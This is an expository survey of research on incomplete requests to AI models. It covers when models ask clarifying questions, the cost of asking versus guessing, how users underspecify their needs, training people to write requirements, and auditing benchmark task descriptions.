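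The models that ask better questions examine the available code or data first. In *Ambig-SWE*, when the instructions required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four per report and Qwen 3 Coder about six, yet both got roughly the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek asked about implementation details that a user often wouldn't know, and Claude Haiku 3.5 used the same three-question template for every report. Trinh and colleagues found a similar advantage in the database tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database but only 11% when it had just the text of the tasks.

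Developers can train models to question better. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each one that missed. A question then earns a positive reward on average if its chance *h* of hitting a gap satisfies

0.3*h* − 0.1(1 − *h*) > 0,

which means *h* above 25%. A further reward for the share of gaps found makes asking worthwhile at even lower odds. After training, the model found more gaps with fewer wasted questions and passed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, though the researchers tested it on only 30 tasks of each kind.

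### The requirements agents miss

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied which unstated requirements coding agents recover without help. They collected 163 changes to real software and compared each request with what the developers finally built. On average, a request left 4.5 important points unstated. For example, one user reported that importing a tab-separated file removed spaces from the ends of entries even with trimming switched off, but didn't say that the fix had to leave comma-separated files alone.

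Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, each running six different models, did best on points about intent and scope. They did worse on points about how the code should be organised and named, and about the detailed rules for the data. Codex covered 42.0% of the points about structure and 41.9% of those about data, while Claude Code's lowest figure was 54.2%, for structure. The agents had no user to ask, so these figures measure what the agents worked out from the request and the existing code. Missed requirements were the most common reason for failure in most combinations of agent and model.

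Models show a similar pattern when they can ask questions. In Fang and colleagues' test, three of five models asked about every missing rounding rule and about two-thirds of missing units. No model asked about more than 12.5% of missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie, or more than 16.7% of missing rules about collections, such as which items count as active. Some of these categories probably contain only a handful of cases. A plausible reason for the difference is that a number without a unit looks incomplete, while a missing rule about ties leaves no visible gap, because any ordinary sorting program will break ties in some order. A model is unlikely to ask about ties, duplicates or order, so users are better off stating those rules themselves.

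### Asking in time

Missing information helps an agent less once it has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They gave agents 84 incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the work, whether or not the agent had asked. In the table, "goal" means the request didn't make clear what to produce, and "input" means it didn't say which data to use. The figures are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

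| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Using online tools, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Changing software, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Changing software, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

The researchers recommend asking about the goal in the first tenth of the work and about inputs in the first half, and warn that information given after the halfway point is worse than none. The figures for online tools partly support this, but on the software tasks even an answer given 90% of the way through beat no answer by 12 to 25 points. The online tool tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so a late answer left little room to recover. Each row covers 18 to 28 pairs of a task and a model, so small differences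 along a row mean little.

On a set of office tasks where models could choose whether to ask for missing information, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both models that asked did so late for questions about the goal.

An agent that asks at the very start, before looking at the files, will miss the gaps that only the files reveal. The best order is probably to explore, then ask, then build, which also fits the results from the freelance software jobs.

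An agent doesn't have to stop working when it asks a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who supervises several agents and is only sometimes available. While an agent waits for a reply, it can finish the parts of its task that don't depend on the answer, such as collecting suppliers' prices, or keep searching the records for the answer. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question.

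### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when the expected cost of guessing exceeds the cost of the answer. If *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *C* the cost of putting it right and *q* the cost to the user of answering, the model should ask when

*p* × *C* > *q*.

If the model has a 10% chance of guessing wrong and a wrong guess means an hour of rework, the expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes. Asking a question that takes the user one minute to answer therefore saves five minutes on average. With these times, asking saves time whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 1/60, or about 1.7%.

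Stating an assumption often takes less of the user's time than asking a question. The user spends, say, 0.2 minutes reading it and loses time to rework only if it is wrong. With a 10% chance of error, the user's expected time for each choice is as follows.

| Rework if the guess is wrong | Ask first | Assume and say so |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 1.2 minutes |
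| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 6.2 minutes |

When a text is short and quick to rewrite, the model does best to state its assumption and go ahead, but when the work would take an afternoon, it does better to ask first. An unstated assumption is usually the worst choice, because the user may discover the error only after acting on the result, when a correction that would have taken three minutes takes an hour. Before an action that nobody can undo, such as sending money or deleting records, even a small doubt justifies a question, because a mistake would do so much harm.

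If only half of a model's questions are about information that is actually missing, as with Claude Opus 4.6's questions about the database tasks, the user spends two minutes for each useful answer instead of one, which is still well under six.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this rule into an assistant. The assistant estimates how much the answer would improve its performance on the task, and asks only if that gain exceeds a penalty for asking. On ambiguous questions and on planning household chores, it performed better and asked fewer questions than assistants that relied on prompting or on training to ask. The rule still depends on a sensible estimate of *p*, and a model that fails to detect a gap effectively sets *p* to zero.

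### What developers want models to do

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a user asks for a word that means "happy", offering only one would be too literal, since the user may want several to choose from. If a user wants an essay to flow better, rewriting its argument would be too liberal, since the user probably doesn't want the content changed. Claude should also consider the aim behind a request and the standards the user would take for granted. For instance, when it fixes one bug, it should point out others it notices but not necessarily fix them.

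The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec contain a rule close to the one above. The model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user a question. When a mistake would matter little, it should make a good attempt, state its assumptions and invite corrections.

Both documents leave the model to judge whether to ask for missing information, and the experiments show that models often judge wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, and GPT-5.4 silently chose which columns to use. Both results are hard to reconcile with either document, though the tests used older models than the current ones.

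### Inferring the answer or asking for it

Asking users questions won't bring out requirements they don't know about. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that payments that time out have usually gone through, so a module that simply retried them would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't thought of this and couldn't have put it in the request, but an agent could discover it by reading the records.

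The researchers built 64 such tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The first instruction covered at most two of them. The agents got either all five requirements or only this first instruction. When they got only the first instruction, they were told either to follow it literally or to treat it as evidence of what the user needed. They could submit their work up to four times, and a simulated user described what had gone wrong after each failed submission. The table gives the share of tasks in which the work met all five requirements.

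| Model | Complete requirements | Partial, followed literally, first submission | Partial, treated as evidence, first submission | Partial, treated as evidence, by the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.3% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% |

Treating the instruction as evidence helped all of these models, but it was far from a substitute for a complete statement. In 72 of 100 failures examined, the agent had mishandled the evidence. In 21, it ran a check that revealed the problem but then never fixed it. Making the agent write a plan first didn't raise the share of tasks completed on the first submission for any of the three models tested that way.

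The case for asking is that a wrong guess nobody catches can make later work fail. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous one. The agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains. Requests that started from code with an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code, and the agents later repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that had begun to fail.

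These requests were meant to be complete, so the mistakes were coding errors, not misreadings of an open request. The study therefore doesn't measure the value of asking. But later work can also build on a wrong guess about what the user wants, and that raises *C* in the rule. A question about the foundations of a long project is therefore worth much more than one about its last step.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different kinds of missing information. Liu and colleagues made sure that the agent could find every requirement in the project, while Trinh and colleagues withheld information that it could get only by asking. Real work involves both kinds. In 100 real coding sessions that Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, but would have had to learn the rest from the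 user. An agent should look up what it can find in the project and ask about anything else, such as a budget or a preference between two acceptable designs.

### Prompting a model to ask first

Since models rarely ask unprompted, a user who wants questions should request them. A prompt based on the evidence above could read:

> Before you start, read the files. Then ask me, in one message, about anything you couldn't find there that would change the result. Check what should happen with ties, duplicates, empty entries and order. For each question, say what you will assume if I don't answer. Don't ask about style.

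Nobody has tested this exact wording. It tells the model to explore first because agents find most gaps by exploring, and to ask before building because late answers help less. It names the rules that models seldom ask about. The stated defaults let the user skip any question whose default is acceptable, and the last line targets the most common kind of needless question in one of the tests above.

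The main drawback of asking questions is that answering them takes the user's time. If each answer takes a minute, four questions are worthwhile when they remove at least a 7% chance of an hour's rework, but for a task that takes five minutes to redo, they would have to remove an 80% chance of rework. When the statement is already complete, the questions waste the user's time. With the strongest encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions about 36% of the full reports, and Sonnet 4 about only 3%.

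The model's questions also recover only part of what is missing, as the freelance jobs in Li and colleagues' study and Ghosh's small comparison of prompts both showed. A user who already knows a requirement should state it and let the model ask about what they haven't thought of.

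## What users manage to specify, and what training adds

Models seldom ask about gaps in a request, so their answers depend largely on what users think to include. Users often leave out something important, although the measured rate depends on who is writing and how researchers define a gap.

### How often real requests are incomplete

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) examines 600 English requests drawn at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats with language models. A model sorted the requests into complete ones, ones missing a minor detail, and ones missing something without which a good answer is difficult. More than 23% fell into the last group. One user wrote that a friend barely talked to them any more and that they didn't know why, which gives a model almost no information to base an answer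 on.

The figure depends on a model's judgement of what matters, and Herlihy and colleagues checked that model's accuracy on artificial requests. Many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting, so the researchers suspect that novices leave out more. GPT-4 answered most of the incomplete requests directly. The researchers attribute this to training, because raters usually judge single replies, and an attempted answer can look more helpful than a question.

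Many people notice what their question left out only after they read the answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. In 203 cases the researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer, and 176 of the new versions added information. Of those 176 original questions, 45% lacked limits on scope, such as a period or a place, 37% lacked a precise technical term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The sample includes only reworded questions, so it shows what people leave out but not how often.

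Users would not find such a gap by checking the answer's sources, because a report can cover the wrong decade and still cite documents that support its claims. When the study removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions, the agents' reports met the original need less well, but the documents they cited supported their claims about as often as before.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 20,574 real sessions with coding agents for moments when the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such moments. In 27% of them, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those cases the instruction had left an important point open. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls, when the developer wanted numbered pages.

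About 12% of all episodes (0.27 × 0.44) were therefore misreadings that a fuller instruction might have prevented. More often, in 38% of episodes, the agent violated a constraint the developer had stated, and Tang and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of these violations to a failure to follow instructions. On this evidence, agents that ignore instructions cause developers more problems than incomplete instructions do. The count excludes cases where developers fixed the code themselves without comment, and the model that assigned causes agreed with human experts only 72% of the time.

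### People and chatbots in medical scenarios

Patients can't check whether a model understood them by running code, as developers usually can. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

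| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task, partly because of what they typed. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

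The models still named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations. A little under half of the 60-point loss therefore occurred during the conversation, because of both missing symptoms and the models' own errors. The rest occurred afterwards, when participants left out of their final answer a condition that the model had mentioned. This division is rough, because a model given few facts tends to list several possibilities, and the missing facts then contribute to a user's wrong choice among them. Still, a fuller description of the symptoms would probably have closed only part of the gap.

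Reading an answer critically is therefore a separate skill from writing a prompt. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a randomised study of training, includes both in its definition of competence with AI.

EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither high benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly people would do. A simulated patient has the whole case in its prompt and reports symptoms reliably when asked, so these tests probably overstate how much of the missing information a model's questions would recover from a real patient.

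### Adapting to a better model

People do better when they can see their mistakes. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) showed 1,893 people a picture and asked them to reproduce it by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, to the more capable DALL-E 3, or to a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt without showing the participant. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

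The researchers scored each prompt by how similar its images were to the target, averaged over ten images. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, they also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, and vice versa. The table shows each combination's gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 with the prompts written for it.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
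|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

The better model, DALL-E 3, produced 51% of the full gain on its own (0.0084 of 0.0164). The rest came from the different prompts people wrote when using it. These prompts were 24% longer but had the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. The same prompts barely improved DALL-E 2's results, which suggests that extra detail helps only when the model can use it.

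The full gain was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the share due to prompts is uncertain (p = 0.024). Still, nobody had trained these users, and the researchers found no sign that adaptation helped skilled participants more than unskilled ones. In MIT Sloan's *Study*, co-author David Holtz says the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers.

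The task made learning easy because participants had the target in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and they saw immediately after each attempt how far off they were. Someone who asks for a business plan has neither advantage. Eaman Jahani, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for open-ended tasks.

### Training people to write requirements

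Without such feedback, novices often change the wrong things. In the 2023 study *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched people without AI expertise design prompts for a chatbot. Participants experimented haphazardly, generalized from single successes or failures, and expected the model to take instructions as a person would.

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, tested whether training could correct this. They showed 30 novices examples of a finished program, such as a travel adviser or a game of Connect Four, and asked them to write a prompt that would reproduce it. The score, out of 100, averaged the share of the program's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the share of the program's features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

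Fifteen of the novices then practised writing requirements for 40 minutes. A tutoring program compared each attempt with an expert's list and hinted at what was missing or wrong. If someone wrote only "use keys to move pieces", the program could show them a version of Tetris in which pieces moved upwards. The control group spent the same amount of time practising with ChatGPT and watching an ordinary YouTube tutorial on prompting, which covered advice such as adopting a persona and giving examples.

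| Group | Score before training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with requirements | 21.9 | 19.1 points |
| Ordinary tutorial and ChatGPT | 24.8 | 0.7 points |

The gain of 19.1 points is about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the trained group's first scores (14.6), a large effect for a short lesson. It came from a drop in omitted requirements, from 5.6 to 3.2 per person. Incorrect requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. When the researchers ran the same prompts on the newer o3-mini, the trained group's gain rose to 23 points, while the control group's rose to only 2. The newer model followed stated requirements better but did not make up for missing ones.

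When people could improve a prompt after seeing ChatGPT's output, 8 of the 15 in the trained group added or changed requirements. Only 2 of the 15 in the control group changed a requirement, while most of the others reworded the prompt or left it alone.

Even so, trained participants averaged only 41 points, and the best scored 63. The sample was small, and the tests resembled the training, though they used different programs. Participants also had to infer requirements from examples that someone else had designed. Working out one's own requirements is harder, and the study did not measure it.

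A larger trial, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such gains last. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,024 students in a Canadian introductory programming course to four kinds of instruction, and analysed the 431 who completed every stage. The students learned to write prompts that make a chatbot teach instead of giving the solution. The researchers scored the prompts on six parts, including the student's level, the difficulty the student was having, and what the chatbot should not reveal. Before the lesson, students scored 24% on average.

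| Instruction | Typical time | Gain straight away | Gain after six weeks | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points | 67.2% |
| Reading worked examples | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points | 70.8% |
| Choosing the right parts | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points | 69.1% |
| Choosing the parts, then writing them | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points | 71.0% |

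All the groups kept some of their gain, but students who had read worked examples lost more than half of theirs. Students already described their problem and their difficulty fairly well before the lesson, and their small gains on those two parts were gone by the end of the course. Students best retained the habit of stating their own level and how they wanted to be taught, information that few people would think a chatbot needs.

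The exam results did not differ significantly between groups, though differences of up to about 7.6 points remain possible. Every group received some instruction, so the trial cannot show whether instruction is better than none. The six-week test scored the prompts against the method the researchers had taught and did not measure whether the chatbot's answers improved.

Evidence from the workplace is weaker. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. One group received ordinary training on Microsoft's Copilot. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" that needs context and feedback, and practised revising prompts over several turns. On a writing task, the second group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the first averaged 17.3, not a significant difference.

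The task was too easy to show much, since 68% of the documents got full marks. A later analysis found more perfect scores in the "thought partner" group (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that measure after seeing the results. More people in that group also failed to hand in a document, and the two groups worked at different times of day. In an earlier task, the same group had to talk the plan through in pairs, then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Their documents scored 10.7 out of 22, against 15.6 for pairs who worked however they liked. Many pairs couldn't carry out the procedure at all, so the result is poor evidence about prompts, but it does show that prescribing a method can do more harm than good.

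These trials compare kinds of training, and none includes a group without AI. A registered trial with university students, *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, has groups with no AI, AI alone, AI with training in prompting, and AI with training and incentives. It is due to end on 18 December 2026.

### Gaps that effort cannot close

Herlihy and colleagues note that people may be "rationally unwilling" to spell out everything they want. Like asking a clarifying question, spelling out a detail isn't worth the effort when the model would probably guess it right and a wrong guess is quick to correct.

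Users can choose to state a requirement only if they are aware of it, and much of what people know at work never comes to mind as a requirement. An office manager who asks for a letter to a client may not think to say that the firm always writes to clients formally, because everyone in the office already does so. Trying harder doesn't help much, since nothing in the request reminds the manager of the rule. The manager remembers it immediately on seeing a letter that begins "Hi Dave".

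Other preferences form only when users have something to react to. Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely give a full specification at the start and often change direction when they see what the agent has produced. Similarly, a homeowner may have no opinion about open shelves until a kitchen design includes them. A checklist or a clarifying question about shelves in general could not have revealed this preference, so a quick draft is the easiest way to find it. Starting a new conversation with the updated requirements then avoids the harm that builds up over a long one.

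Users' lack of expertise is a further obstacle. The medical participants could not be expected to know which symptom separates a migraine from a bleed in the brain, and people have no reason to mention a fact if they don't know it matters. They may also not know the precise term for what they are asking about. In one benchmark question from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, the vague version asks about "pain relievers" and the risk of a type of stroke, while the original asks about non-aspirin NSAIDs, the group that includes ibuprofen. The vague version also covers paracetamol and opioids, but a user who has never heard of NSAIDs can't make it more exact.

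Loweimi and colleagues write that "knowing which of those blanks matter is itself expertise", which undermines the advice to simply be more specific. The users who most need a complete problem statement are often the least able to write one, because they are asking about a subject they don't understand.

### How far expertise helps

People who know the subject write better statements. When Ma and colleagues tried out their tasks before the main study, experts got full marks and novices averaged 28%. In the main study, prompts that stated more requirements correctly tended to produce better programs, with a correlation of 0.71. The advice to specify fully therefore works well for a tax adviser asking about tax or an engineer describing a bridge.

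Experts also leave gaps. Ma and colleagues cite research in which experts needed many attempts to refine their requirements for complicated tasks. Specialists wrote the incomplete research methods described earlier. An expert knows which facts matter but, after years in a field, may have stopped noticing some of them.

Expertise may therefore show most clearly when a user reviews the first draft. An accountant can quickly see that a cash-flow forecast has left out a tax payment, whether or not the prompt mentioned it, while a novice may accept the forecast. Training that teaches only how to write the request does not change this difference.

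### Rewriting software and stored context

If users can't supply every requirement, software might do it for them. The simplest method is to have one model rewrite the prompt in more detail before another answers it. In the image experiment, GPT-4's rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 from 0.0164 to 0.0069, a 58% drop (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). MIT Sloan incorrectly describes this as a 58% fall in performance. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which might improve a picture for someone with no particular image in mind but makes a copy of a specific image less accurate.

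Information theory explains the limit. Let W be what the user wants, P the prompt and R the rewritten prompt. If the rewriting model sees only P, then

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; P),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A rewrite can't contain more information about this user's wishes than the prompt did. It can only add what users in general tend to want, and express the request in a form that the next model handles better.

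Those additions can still be useful. Laban and colleagues cite work by Sarkar and colleagues in which answers improved when a system rewrote users' instructions to fill gaps. Ma and colleagues ran their participants' prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular rewriting tool. It raised the control group's gain from 0.7 points to 7.3, partly by adding common requirements such as a message for a tied game. But it never added an unusual one, such as crossing out the winning cells, to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it.

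The tool also introduced errors. Five participants asked for a list lettered A, B, C, and for four of them it changed the letters to numbers. When two others asked for something "interactive", it rewrote their requests to ask for a web application, which was much harder to build and worked badly. Users who see the rewritten prompt can correct such changes and may notice a requirement they had forgotten, but the participants in the image experiment never saw their rewritten prompts.

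Stored context can add information that the prompt lacks, because it comes from the user's earlier work. Loweimi and colleagues advise keeping information that stays true across tasks, such as the audience, house style and product definition, in a permanent file or project, and limiting each prompt to the current objective and new facts. For the office manager, one stored line about formal letters would cover every client.

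Stored context fills some gaps better than others. A file could hold a lasting preference from the junior researchers' reworded questions, such as always wanting a comparison table. But the period or place under study usually changes with each question, and users can't store a technical term they have never met. Someone also has to keep the file current, since an out-of-date fact in it would mislead the model on every task.

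A model may also break a stored rule, as the developers who objected to broken constraints found. The tests of standing files for coding agents found little benefit, but those files mostly describe a project, so the tests did not measure how well a file supplies a person's unstated preferences.

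## Testing a statement, and the errors a complete one leaves

Writers seldom notice gaps in their own problem statements, so testing a statement works better than rereading it. The writer lists the requirements, writes a check for each, runs the prompt several times, and looks for answers that differ even though they all fit the statement. Testing also separates faults in the statement from the model's mistakes, which better wording may not prevent.

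### A check for every requirement

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits coding benchmarks in much this way. Its auditing agent splits a task description into clauses that can be tested separately, then records whether a test covers each clause and whether the program meets it. The table shows the same breakdown for the earlier request to remove duplicates from a list of email addresses.

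| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Addresses that differ only in capital letters are the same | Put the result in lower case and look for repeats |
| Keep the first copy, spelled as it is | Compare each returned address with its first copy in the original |
| Keep the original order | Compare the order of the result with the original |
| Drop blank entries | Look for blanks in the result |
| Leave the original unchanged | Compare the original list before and after |

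A program that returns an empty list passes all five checks. The writer needs a sixth check, that everyone on the original list appears in the result. This requirement is so obvious that the statement only implies it. A writer can find weak checks by trying them on an answer that is certainly wrong, such as an empty one, and on one that is certainly right. Yao and colleagues run each benchmark's tests on the software before any change, because a test that already passes then cannot show whether the change works.

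A person or a model has to check a requirement such as a formal tone, and a model's verdicts vary too. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two models judge 138 coding tasks twice with identical instructions, and the models' joint verdict changed on six.

### How many runs a test needs

If a model breaks a requirement in a fraction *f* of its answers, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs contain no failure is

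(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A writer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 runs if the failure rate is 1%. The table gives the chance of seeing no failures.

| Failure rate | 5 runs | 20 runs | 59 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 5% | under 0.1% |
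| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

After *n* runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence, for 20 runs or more). After 20 good answers, for example, it could be as high as about 14%.

Runs are cheap for short tasks. Richter and Papadakis report that one attempt at each of 378 short Python tasks cost $1.30 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and estimate that 300 attempts at each would cost over $391, or about a dollar per task. Reading 300 answers takes far longer than generating them, which is the main reason to automate the checks. For a single request, two or three runs are usually enough to show the most common failures.

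Runs also test only the inputs they use, so they should cover several inputs, including awkward ones such as an email list with blanks. Richter and Papadakis had a model propose typical and extreme inputs, then automatically changed the inputs' signs, lengths and contents.

The writer should also repeat the whole test after a model update, though small changes in the failure rate are hard to detect. If the rate doubles from 5% to 10%, 59 runs of each version would produce about three failures with the old version and six with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 430 runs of each version are needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

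### Reading the differences

When answers differ or fail a check, the writer has to decide what to change.

| What happened | What to change |
|---|---|
| The answers differ, and all of them are acceptable | Nothing |
| The answers differ and all fit the text, but only some are acceptable | Add the missing requirement to the statement |
| An answer breaks a requirement that the text states | Correct the answer or run the prompt again |
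| A check rejects an acceptable answer | Loosen the check |
| A check accepts an unacceptable answer | Tighten the check, and add the requirement if the text lacks it |

Comparing a model's sampled answers reveals a gap in the statement only if the answers differ. Richter and Papadakis simulated an assistant that asked a clarifying question whenever its sampled programs behaved differently. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the 75.8% it reached with the original wording. Part of the shortfall came from tasks where the programs all agreed on a wrong solution, so the assistant never asked.

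A reader who doesn't know the intended answer can find some of these gaps. Aggarwal and Hu had their judges imagine competent developers who each wrote a correct fix from the task description alone, then asked whether every such fix would pass the tests. The judges listed each detail the tests required and marked it as settled by the text, settled by convention, or open. For each open detail, they described a reasonable fix that would violate it. A writer can give a model the same instructions, along with a problem statement and its checks.

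Both judges flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had found too strict, and 4% of those known to be fine. These were clear cases, so the method probably does worse on borderline ones. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used a similar filter and kept a coding task only if three models all rated its description adequate.

The most convincing test is to have someone do the work from the text alone. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* for task descriptions they had repaired. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a program from the new text, and they accepted the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests.

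### Gaps that careful authors leave

Benchmark authors leave gaps in their task descriptions even though unclear tasks spoil their measurements. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from Python projects, selected from 1,699 after three experts had reviewed each one, partly to remove unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a further review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

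The audit covered only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set. It still amounts to 82 of the 138 audited problems, or 16% of the full 500. In one of them, the original developers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description mentions only one of the faults, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed.

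OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, for which people had added requirements and function names to the task descriptions. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 of the 731 public tasks broken. Engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

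Dan and colleagues later repaired 391 of the tasks and removed 89. These 480 tasks were 66% of the set, but about half of them had faults in the grading software or test environment. In 141 tasks, or 19% of the set, the tests required something the description never mentioned. Most repairs for this fault were short additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list.

One task asked for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If the program couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the name of the application's folder, which was "Sample.app" in the test. The hidden test expected "Sample", and no system had ever passed. The revised task statement said to remove the extension and leave unreadable fields empty, and all five systems then solved the task.

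DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch, so they were free of the untidy discussions that surround real software changes. Yao and colleagues still classed 29 of the prompts as underspecified. They used extra tests that DeepSWE's own solutions passed. A requirement counted as ambiguous if the prompt didn't state it and most of the models that had passed the official tests didn't meet it. This rule can be too harsh, since a model may skip a clearly implied requirement when nothing rewards meeting it. It also misses any gap that most models happen to fill as the task's author would.

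Other fields have the same problem. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major faults in 25.7% of them. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding and 41.5% in medicine. In mathematics and science, about two-thirds of the faults were in the instructions. The percentages are rough because the agent makes mistakes. On one benchmark, 58% of its findings matched repairs the maintainers had made independently, or 71% counting partial matches. Some of the unmatched findings may also have been real faults.

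### One DeepSWE task with two readings

One of the 29 DeepSWE tasks concerns Textual, a Python library for building interfaces in a text terminal. Its log windows scroll down automatically as new lines arrive. The task is to stop this when the user has scrolled up to read older lines. The prompt also asks for a flag, `is_following_end`, but never defines it. It says that with automatic scrolling on, new lines should scroll the window "only when the widget is already following the end".

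On one reading, the flag is true whenever the newest line is in view. On the other, automatic scrolling must also be on.

| Automatic scrolling | Newest line in view | Flag, by position alone | Flag, by position and scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | True | True |
| On | No | False | False |
| Off | Yes | True | False |
| Off | No | False | False |

Both readings make sense. A program that uses the flag to hide a "jump to latest" button needs only the position, while one that uses it to label the log as live needs both conditions. The authors' solution used both conditions. Yao and colleagues opened an empty log with automatic scrolling off, the case in the third row, and all 30 programs they tested reported true.

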